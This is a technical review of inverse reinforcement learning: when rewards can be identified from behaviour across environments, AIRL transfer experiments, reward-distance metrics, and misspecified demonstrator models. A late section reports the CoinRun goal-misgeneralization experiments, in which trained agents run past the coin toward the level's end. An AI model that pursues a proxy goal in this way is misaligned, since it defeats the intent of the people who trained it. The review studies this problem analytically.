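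The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose that in each of three states A, B and C, action x leads to B, while y leads to A or C with equal probability. All three states are linked. But if we add 100 to the reward in A and subtract 100 from the reward in C, the agent's behavior doesn't change, because y is still worth the same on average. If y later led only to A, the original and altered rewards would produce very different behavior. The proof fails at the claim that all possible next states must have the same potential. When outcomes are random, only the average potential has to be the same for each action.

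Cao and colleagues replace the condition with an exact one. Choose any action b as a reference. A policy has a state-only explanation if and only if some function v satisfies

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

for every state s and action a. If a solution exists, the policy identifies the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions whose expected next value is the same for every action. As noted earlier, two discount factors require the same condition. In the example with x and y, the function that is 1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C has an expected next value of 0 for both actions, so identification fails.

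They also show that the exact condition holds exactly when all states are linked, provided that either every action has a single outcome or each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The example has only two actions for three possible next states. Adding a third action that always leads to A would be enough to identify the reward.

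When states aren't all linked, there are two sets of states such that the agent is in the first set now exactly when it will be in the second one step later. One example is the chessboard described earlier, where every move changes color. Identification fails for the same reason as before.

Checking the exact condition requires the transition probabilities, which users of adversarial IRL usually don't have. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that a related rank condition holds with high probability in large state spaces, even if the transition probabilities are unknown. This argument may not apply to real environments, which can have structure that random matrices almost never have. For example, exogenous variables such as the weather violate the exact condition regardless of the number of states.

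### If the demonstrator also cares about its actions

A state-only reward can be identified and still be wrong, for example if the demonstrator in environment 1 liked doing x. The observer can sometimes detect this without a second environment, because Cao and colleagues' equations may have no solution. Suppose that in every state x leads to B and y leads to C. Under a state-only reward, the advantage of x over y is γ(V(B) − V(C)) in every state, so the demonstrator must take x equally often everywhere. A demonstrator that takes x 73 percent of the time in A but only 60 percent in B can't have a state-only reward. But a demonstrator that likes x by the same amount in every state would pass this check, even though its reward depends on the action. If the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to solving them, which roughly minimizes how much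 the reward depends on the action.

Benchmarks in the original environments give some idea of how much the restriction lowers performance. On a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, a policy trained with AIRL scored 1,839.8 when g could depend on the action and 891.9 when it couldn't, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. Part of the gap may arise because the usual reward for this task penalizes motor effort, which depends on the action. The restriction lowered scores much less on the other three tasks. For instance, the score of a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, fell from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3.

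*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Boots and Yip, 2019) lets the reward depend on the action and restricts the shaping term instead. It trains the potential Φ to equal the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions influence what happens next. Qureshi et al. report that the method learned near-optimal rewards and did significantly better than earlier IRL methods. In the formula for rewards that fit, this amounts to setting v to empowerment. Since the demonstrator's behavior is consistent with any v, this choice is an assumption about the demonstrator. It will produce misleading rewards if the demonstrator most values states where it has little control, such as a charging dock.

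### Testing a reward by retraining

To test whether a learned reward transfers, experimenters usually train a simulated demonstrator on a known reward, learn a reward from its demonstrations, change the dynamics, and train a new policy on the learned reward. They score the new policy by its return under the known reward. On their project page, Fu and colleagues compare the older practice of evaluating a reward in the environment where it was learned to "testing on your training set".

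Their simplest test used problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, where the agent received a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could depend on the action, it recovered a shaped reward. After the experimenters drew new transition probabilities, policies trained on the state-only reward did as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the shaped reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Randomly drawn probabilities almost always satisfy Cao and colleagues' exact condition, so identification was possible in principle, but the proof for g covers only actions that each have a single possible outcome.

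The other two tests used continuous movement. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, it had to go around a wall on the left side, and at test time around a wall on the right. In the other test, the demonstrator was an intact ant that ran forward, and the new policy had to control an ant with two front legs shrunk and disabled. The scores are averages over five runs:

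| What carried over to the new environment | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories. The copied policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy but no usable reward.

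In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The copied policy and the AIRL reward that depended on actions both led the agent toward the old route, which was now blocked. On the disabled ant, the state-only reward closed about half the gap between the copied policy and one trained on the true reward. The ant learned to turn its body to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, which the demonstrator had never done.

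The comparison between the two AIRL rewards is the best evidence that the state-only restriction matters. The GAN-GCL rewards are less informative because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, that method performed poorly even in the original environments. The researchers also limited g to a linear function in both continuous tasks, while h was a small neural network. A linear function of the ant's state can reward forward speed but can't describe a gait in any detail, so this choice may have contributed to the transfer.

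Retraining is also difficult in practice because a new policy starts out behaving badly, and the learned reward is least reliable for bad behavior. By the end of the original training, the agent behaves much like the demonstrator, so the discriminator gets few examples of bad behavior and f can become inaccurate for it. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on the agent's moves from the previous 20 rounds.

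A good score in one new environment doesn't show that a reward is disentangled. In the three-state example, AIRL could return the correct rewards for B and C and g(A) = 10. This reward would pass a test in environment 2, where the agent leaves A at once. In environment 3, where x keeps the agent in A, the agent would almost never leave under this reward, although the demonstrator leaves 55 percent of the time it has the choice.

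A bad score is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the reward or from the algorithm that trains the new policy. Training on the true reward is a partial control, since it shows that the algorithm can solve the task with that reward. But a learned reward with the same optimal policy may still be harder to train on, and we can't tell from the score of 130.3 how much of the shortfall is due to that difficulty.

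### Attempts to reproduce and improve on the results

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran the ant test with a different method. It learns a state-only reward by comparing how often the demonstrator and the learning agent visit each state, so it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects trajectories from that policy, and estimates the ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the agent's for every state in those trajectories. It then adjusts the reward so that trajectories with many states the agent visits too rarely earn more.

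AIRL evaluates single moves, so f has to include the value of later rewards. Ni and colleagues' method does not need h because it trains a policy for each new version of the reward, and that training takes later rewards into account. Their proof that the method learns disentangled rewards relies on Fu and colleagues' theorem about linked states, so the proof needs the same correction.

Their reward scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and maximum entropy IRL scored 145.5 when they restricted it to state-only rewards. Neither method is adversarial or has a separate shaping function, so a state-only reward seems to be enough for this amount of transfer. Ni and colleagues also report 232.5 for their own method, but this is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable to the averages.

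They could not reproduce AIRL's result on the disabled ant and copied the published score of 130.3 instead. They also copied a score of −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, but that is the maze score, and the ant score is −58.8. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that the transferred policy fails.

On four standard benchmarks without any change in dynamics, their version of AIRL never exceeded 19 percent of the demonstrator's return, even after extensive tuning. When they trained a policy from scratch on the reward it had learned for Half-Cheetah, the return was slightly below zero. New policies trained on rewards from their own method and from maximum entropy IRL reached 79 to 102 percent of the demonstrator's return on the same benchmarks.

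These failures may be partly due to a change in the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which learns only from fresh experience. Ni and colleagues replaced it with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that soft actor-critic can make AIRL much better at imitating the demonstrator but makes the learned reward transfer less well. It recommends learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, which also uses fresh experience, and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment. If this is right, successful imitation is not good evidence that a reward will transfer.

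Some tests described as tests of reward transfer don't train a new policy on the learned reward. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL by dividing the task among several sub-policies, each with its own state-only reward. In its experiments on altered ants, the trained policy runs directly in the new environment, so the scores measure how well the policy transfers, not the reward. An ordinary AIRL policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, which is 40 percent of the 335.4 achieved by training on the true reward. Retraining on Fu and colleagues' learned reward achieved a similar 41 percent on their disabled ant. A score of this size is therefore evidence of reward transfer only if a policy copied directly to the same robot does much worse, as it did in Fu and colleagues' test.

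### Rewards that change over time

A state-only reward can also fail to transfer if the demonstrator's goals change during the task. An animal may explore, then look for water when thirsty, then go home. If the reward can differ at every step, a separate value function remains undetermined for each step, and observing behavior as a deadline approaches no longer helps. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the possibilities with assumptions about how the reward varies.

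One assumption is sparsity, meaning that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backward from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch of the task that a single fixed reward can explain, then repeats the search on the part before it. This greedy method finds the smallest number of changes, because a fixed reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it, so extending each stretch as far as possible never adds a change. Several rewards may fit within a stretch, though, and the algorithm picks one of them.

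The method needs a lot of data. In a grid of 25 squares with 50 steps and five reward changes, the algorithm found all five changes every time when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only about one, because the estimated policy was so uncertain that fewer changes were enough to explain it.

The transfer tests used the other assumption, that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features that stay the same throughout the task. The algorithm has to discover both the features and the weights. Minimizing the number of features directly is too hard, so the algorithm minimizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix with one column of rewards per step.

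Shehab and colleagues learned rewards in an open grid, where the demonstrator's attraction to home and to water drifted over time. They then computed the best policy for each reward in a grid with added walls and in one where some squares held the agent in place 80 percent of the time. The score is the log-likelihood that this policy gives to the behavior of an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better:

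| Source of the policy | Added walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| State-only reward whose weights follow a random walk | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| State-only reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In the grid with walls, the copied policy predicted behavior better than either state-only baseline, although the true reward was also state-only. The fixed reward had the correct features but couldn't represent changing goals. The reward with few features predicted best, but the true reward in this test had only two features.

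### Comparing rewards without retraining

Another way to evaluate a learned reward is to measure its distance from the true one directly, which avoids training policies. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC, which ignores shaping and scale. For a reward R(s,a,s′), let m(s) be the average reward for moves that start in s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC first replaces R with

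R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R doesn't change the result, because the changes in m and M cancel it exactly. The distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the transformed rewards over a chosen distribution of moves. The distance is 0 if one transformed reward is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In the three-state example, EPIC detects differences between rewards that behavior in a single environment can miss. If we draw states, actions and next states uniformly, the next-state version of the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward and the folded reward is at distance 0.66, although the two produce the same behavior in environment 1. The state-only reward with g(A) = 10 is at distance 0.84, although it would pass a retraining test in environment 2.

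The distance calculation doesn't use transition probabilities, so two rewards at distance zero over all conceivable moves have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by planning with the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. They tested this in a maze with a wall that moved, similar to the maze in the AIRL experiments. Rewards close to the true one worked in both versions of the maze. Both kinds of AIRL reward were far from the true one and failed in the changed maze, although the state-only kind had succeeded in Fu and colleagues' test.

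Because EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, its averages include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. A neural network trained on real moves can give almost any value for these. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Blake Wulfe and colleagues show that such values can make EPIC useless for comparing learned rewards. Their alternative, DARD, uses an approximate model of the dynamics to evaluate rewards only on moves close to those in the training data. In simulated physical tasks, it predicted the performance of retrained policies significantly better than EPIC did. But a reward may be accurate on moves that were possible in the old environment and wrong on moves that are possible only in the new one. When the two environments allow different moves, the comparison should use a dynamics model and moves from the new one.

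STARC distances, developed by Skalse and colleagues, depend on the dynamics, which is why the true and folded rewards were at distance zero in environment 1 but not in environment 2. A STARC distance computed with the training dynamics therefore can't show whether a reward will transfer, but one computed with the new dynamics can, without training a policy there. All three distances require the true reward, so researchers can use them to evaluate IRL methods in simulation but not to check a reward inferred from a person or an animal.

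## When the observed agent does not fit the assumptions

The guarantees for combining environments rest on four assumptions. The demonstrator has the same reward in every environment. The observer knows the rule by which the demonstrator turns that reward into behavior, such as soft optimality with a given λ. The observer also knows the dynamics and the discount factor. The demonstrator works out what is best anew in each environment. People, animals and trained networks can violate any of these assumptions, and some violations do far more damage than others.

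### When no single reward fits

If the combined linear equations from several records have no solution, at least one assumption is false. In the three-state example, environments 1 and 2 together show that x and y have the same reward and that a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in C. The demonstrator should therefore take x 71 percent of the time in a third environment where x leads to B only nine times in ten. If it takes x 60 percent of the time instead, no reward r(s,a) fits all three records.

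The contradiction doesn't show which assumption is false. A demonstrator would take x 60 percent of the time if B had become worth only 0.45 more than C to it, if its reward were unchanged and λ were 2.2, or if it wrongly believed that x led to B only four times in ten. The contradiction could also be due to chance, because a share estimated from 20 choices has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

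Finding a reward that fits the records is only weak evidence for the assumptions. Environments 1, 2 and 3 supply three observed shares, and the reward has three unknown numbers apart from the constant, so some reward fits whatever the demonstrator does. The observer would need a fourth environment to discover that an assumption is wrong.

### Assuming the wrong decision rule

Some mistakes about the decision rule are harmless. By Kang's equivalence, an agent with a preference for entropy behaves the same way in every environment as an agent subject to hidden random shocks. Records of behavior therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, but both lead to the same reward.

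Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far the rule a demonstrator actually uses to turn a reward into a policy can differ from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. In their setup, the demonstrator applies the actual rule to the true reward, and the observer finds a reward that would produce the same policy under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to this difference if the inferred reward is always close enough to the true one.

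*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact answers for a single environment and three common assumptions about the demonstrator. One is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ) but calculates Q as if it would act optimally afterwards.

| What the observer assumes | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies right | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right |
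|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong λ | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the likeliest |
| Soft optimality | A wrong λ | A wrong λ, and others with no simple description |

A wrong λ only rescales the inferred reward, and the two errors cancel in every prediction as long as the demonstrator's λ stays the same.

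The assumption of exact optimality leaves no room for error because the observer's only information is the set of optimal actions. If the demonstrator's actual decision rule ever produces a different set, the observer infers a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

The entry for Boltzmann rationality and optimal policies is the most permissive. It covers, for example, a demonstrator that takes the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. It doesn't cover every soft-optimal demonstrator, because one that allows for its own later mistakes may prefer a safe route to the route that would be best for an agent that never makes mistakes.

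These results only distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones, so a tiny error could count as a failure. Skalse and Abate therefore also measure the error with a STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, for any rule under which behavior varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can change the inferred reward by a STARC distance of almost 1.

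The proof uses demonstrators that are nearly indifferent. In environment 1, the demonstrator takes x 50.25 percent of the time if a step in B is worth 0.01 more than a step in C, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The policies are almost identical, but the rankings are opposite. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can consist of a large shaping term, which has no effect on behavior, plus a tiny preference.

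This result is a good reason to distrust a ranking inferred from behavior that is close to random, but it doesn't imply that the resulting mistakes will do much harm. STARC distances ignore scale, and a demonstrator that barely prefers B to C loses only 0.01 if an assistant takes it to C.

Skalse and Abate also point out that their analysis is worst-case, so one badly behaved pair of rewards is enough for a failure. Excluding implausible rewards in advance might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't excluded too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites milder experimental results from Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behavior could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

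### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

A person's discount factor γ is hard to determine, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates vary widely. They prove that any error in γ, however small, can produce a reward at a STARC distance of nearly 0.5 or more from the true one. Two rewards at distance 0.5 are essentially unrelated.

The cause is the residual left when a shaping term uses the wrong discount factor γ. Behavior in one environment doesn't limit the size of this residual. In their example, an agent can go from a start state straight to a final state or make a detour through a middle state. If the middle state has a potential of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the value of the detour by 10. If the potential is 100,000, the same error changes the value by 1,000, which could outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about.

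Observing several environments can remove this problem. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and the records identify it up to a constant, no free potential is left. A small mistake about γ then causes only a small error in the inferred reward, unless the environments are nearly alike.

In environments 1, 2 and 3, for example, the true γ is 0.5, and the rewards in A and C are both 1 lower than in B. An observer who assumed that γ was 0.55 would conclude that the rewards in A and C are 0.96 and 0.82 lower than in B. These estimates imply a slight preference for C over A that the demonstrator doesn't have, but they are close enough to be useful. An observer who let the reward depend on the next state couldn't count on the estimates being this close, because no change in dynamics rules out next-state shaping.

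Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest mistake about the transition probabilities can also lead to an error of nearly 0.5 or more. The proof uses redistribution, so it applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, folded potentials can cause similar errors in a single environment, and varied environments again limit them. Skalse and Abate recommend algorithms designed to tolerate such mistakes, and mention one by Viano and colleagues that handles wrong dynamics.

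A demonstrator with no fixed discount factor is a harder case. Much evidence from psychology and economics suggests that people discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Unlike an agent with a fixed discount factor, a hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 2 and a reward of 3 that arrives two steps later. When the smaller reward is five steps away, the weighted values are 2/6 = 0.33 and 3/8 = 0.38, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the values are 2 and 3/3 = 1, so the agent takes the smaller one.

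*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behavior of agents that discount non-exponentially generally contains too little information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. By contrast, for a soft-optimal agent with a known discount factor, every reward that fits the behavior at least gives the correct optimal policy in the observed environment.

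### Reward or irrationality

So far the observer has assumed a particular rule for how the agent acts on its reward, and that rule may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer cannot instead infer both the rule and the reward from behavior without further assumptions.

One approach is to describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behavior if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

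Without assumptions about how an agent plans, its behavior doesn't rule out any reward, because its planner could ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. This also limits an assistant trying to help the agent. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

A natural reply is that we should prefer simple explanations, and a planner that ignores the reward seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They construct three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

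- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns the observed policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and greedily maximizes the immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and greedily minimizes the immediate reward.

All three need little more than a description of the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since a planner and a reward together determine the policy. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains more information and so takes a longer program. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is short.

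Another possible explanation is that the person wants the exact opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behavior, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. This second pair is almost exactly as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that observing the person in more environments need not resolve this ambiguity. Whether it does depends on what the observer assumes stays the same across environments. If the planner can differ in each environment, any reward is consistent with any observed behavior, so further environments give no information about the reward.

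Requiring the same reward in every environment slightly narrows the possible explanations. The demonstrator mostly takes x in environment 1 and y in environment 2. A greedy agent with one fixed reward r(s,a) would behave the same way in both, so this difference rules out the second and third explanations.

Adding environments doesn't rule out the first explanation, in which the planner ignores the reward. Such a planner can still respond to the environment, for instance by always heading for B. Its program could even contain a complete copy of the realistic planner and the realistic reward, and use them to decide what to do while ignoring the reward it receives. It would then match the demonstrator in every environment and be hardly any longer than the realistic account, so a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out either.

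The observations also fit an agent with the negated reward and a negative λ. The soft-optimal policy depends on the reward and λ only through their ratio, so changing the sign of both does not change it in any environment. An agent with λ = −1 tends to choose the worst action by its own reward, so if it dislikes B, it behaves exactly like the demonstrator that likes B. Environments 1, 2 and 3 identify the reward up to a constant only because the observer assumes that λ is positive.

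More environments therefore help only if the observer fixes the decision rule, or at least restricts it to a narrow family, such as soft-optimal rules with one positive λ. Within such a family, varied environments can distinguish a liking for B from a liking for x.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary restrictions normative assumptions and stress that observation alone can't supply them. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests people already share many of these assumptions.

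An experimenter can get some of the missing information by adding a known reward. If a payment of 1 for taking x raises the share of x in environment 1 from 73 to 88 percent, the log odds have risen by 1, so λ must be 1 and not −1. This assumes that the payment is worth 1 to the demonstrator. That assumption is normative too, but most people would find it easier to accept than one about the demonstrator's entire planning process.

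### Demonstrators that are only slightly wrong

Arbitrary irrationality makes inference impossible, but most demonstrators are at least roughly competent. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens only gradually as such a demonstrator gets worse. They assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward close to the true one, as a person with a slightly mistaken idea of the task might be. The demonstrations then lead the observer to that nearby reward. An agent that plans with the inferred reward loses at most a constant multiple of the sum of the bound for a perfect demonstrator and the largest loss that the actual demonstrator incurs in any of the environments. More demonstrations reduce the bound but not the demonstrator's loss.

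The guarantee also covers a demonstrator whose λ differs from the value the observer assumes, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. If the observer assumes λ = 1 in environment 1, a demonstrator that responds to rewards 20 percent less strongly than assumed loses 0.004 in reward and entropy bonus combined. One that responds 40 percent less strongly loses 0.018, about four times as much.

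The guarantee requires the same nearby reward to explain the demonstrator's behavior in every environment. Many human errors don't meet this condition. A person who misunderstands how one of the environments works, or who discounts hyperbolically, may seem to want different things in different environments. In that case the bound doesn't apply, even if each mistake is small.

Kim and colleagues consider several imperfect demonstrators and assume only that each one's return is within ε of the best possible, without assuming any particular pattern of errors. A reward is now feasible if the demonstrator's return comes within ε of the upper bound computed from v, instead of having to reach it. Each demonstrator thus has its own feasible set, and the true reward must lie in all of them.

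Suppose that in environment 1 the reward depends only on the state and a demonstrator always takes x. If the demonstrator is optimal, C can't be worth more than B. If it may fall short of optimal by up to 0.2, C may be worth up to 0.2 more than B per step. A second demonstrator that also always takes x, but falls short by at most 0.05, would lower this bound to 0.05.

The joint set never grows as demonstrators are added. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if a new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its ε, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has tried. This condition is strict. If the earlier demonstrators have covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 30 percent of its time on others, the condition holds only if its ε is below 0.003. For comparison, the rewards sum to 1, so the average reward in a task with 400 pairs is 0.0025.

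They also give two conditions under which every reward in the joint set makes the truly optimal behavior optimal or nearly so. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions about as often as an optimal agent would, and that the limits ε are small. The other is that every seriously wrong reward violates some demonstrator's limit, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Two standard alternatives, fitting a separate noise level to each demonstrator and learning from a ranking of the demonstrators, can do worse. Kim and colleagues construct data for which both keep a fixed error while the joint set's error becomes as small as we like.

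The weak point is that somebody has to supply the limits. If a demonstrator's limit is too high, their behavior rules out very little. If it is too low, the observer may discard the true reward, and will notice only if no reward remains.

Kim and colleagues keep the environment fixed in their theory. Their approach should extend to several environments, because each demonstrator's inequality could use the dynamics and the function v of that demonstrator's environment while all the inequalities constrain the same reward. This extension would tolerate mistakes and keep the advantages of varied dynamics. Unlike Villin and colleagues' guarantee, it would also allow a demonstrator to make different mistakes in different environments.

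### Agents that do not re-optimize

The remaining assumption is that the demonstrator replans for each environment. A person who hasn't noticed a change won't replan, and neither will a neural network whose weights are fixed after training if its inputs don't reveal the change.

Suppose a network trained in environment 1 takes x 73 percent of the time and continues to do so in environments 2 and 3. The equations still have a solution, the reward λ log π(a|s), under which an agent follows the same policy whatever the dynamics. The three environments satisfy the rank condition, so the observer would conclude with apparent certainty that the network's reward favors x and gives no weight to B.

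The inferred reward correctly predicts what the frozen network will do, but it poorly predicts what would happen if training continued. A network that had learned to take x because x led to B would then learn to take y in environment 2, while the inferred reward predicts that it would keep taking x. An observer can't tell from the records whether the network takes x out of habit or because it really prefers that action.

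An observer who assumes a state-only reward would at least notice the problem. The unchanged 73 percent implies that B is worth 1 more than C in environment 1 and 1 less in environment 2, so no state-only reward fits both. Looking for this kind of contradiction is a useful check on networks trained with a state-only reward.

The best-known experiments on this kind of failure use CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the end required the same behavior. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible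 place.

The trained agent tended to miss the coin and continue to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that the agent typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, trained its standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so the problem wasn't too little training. Every level had the coin in the same place, which meant that none of them distinguished the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

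Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents missed the coin in tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level during training was enough for agents to find it everywhere else too.

A reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behavior in the training levels, but they predict different behavior in the test levels, where the coin has been moved. If the agent is optimal in the test levels, an observer using IRL can conclude from its running past the coin that the coin is not its goal. But training never corrected the network's behavior in levels like these, so there is little reason to assume that it is optimal for any simple reward. It may be trying to reach the end, or it may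 just have learned to keep moving right.

More levels could help distinguish these two explanations. If the end of a level were on the left, an agent whose goal is to reach the end should turn around, and one with a habit of moving right should not. An agent that failed to turn around might still have that goal but not recognize the end in an unfamiliar place. Success in a level that requires new behavior is therefore stronger evidence about a goal than failure is.

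The follow-up experiment also tested an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward information from them. It learned to pursue the coin. Since it had received no more information about the reward than the standard agent, the different outcome must have come from the learning method. A trained agent's behavior in a new environment therefore depends on more than the reward it was trained on.

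Kim and colleagues tested joint feasible sets on language model fine-tuning, where supervision often comes from human raters of varying reliability. They aimed to learn from imperfect demonstrations and did not vary the environment in their analysis.

It isn't obvious how to vary the dynamics for a model that only writes text. If the state is the text so far and an action is the next word, the action always adds that word to the text. Since these dynamics can't be changed, we can't tell from the model's word probabilities whether it chooses a word for its own sake or for what the word leads to.

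An experimenter has more options with a model that uses tools, because they can change what a command does. If the commands that save and delete a file swap effects, a model whose goal is to keep the file should switch commands too. It can do this with fixed weights, but only if its instructions or the results of its own commands reveal the swap. An observer who sees it use the old command should therefore first check whether it had that information.
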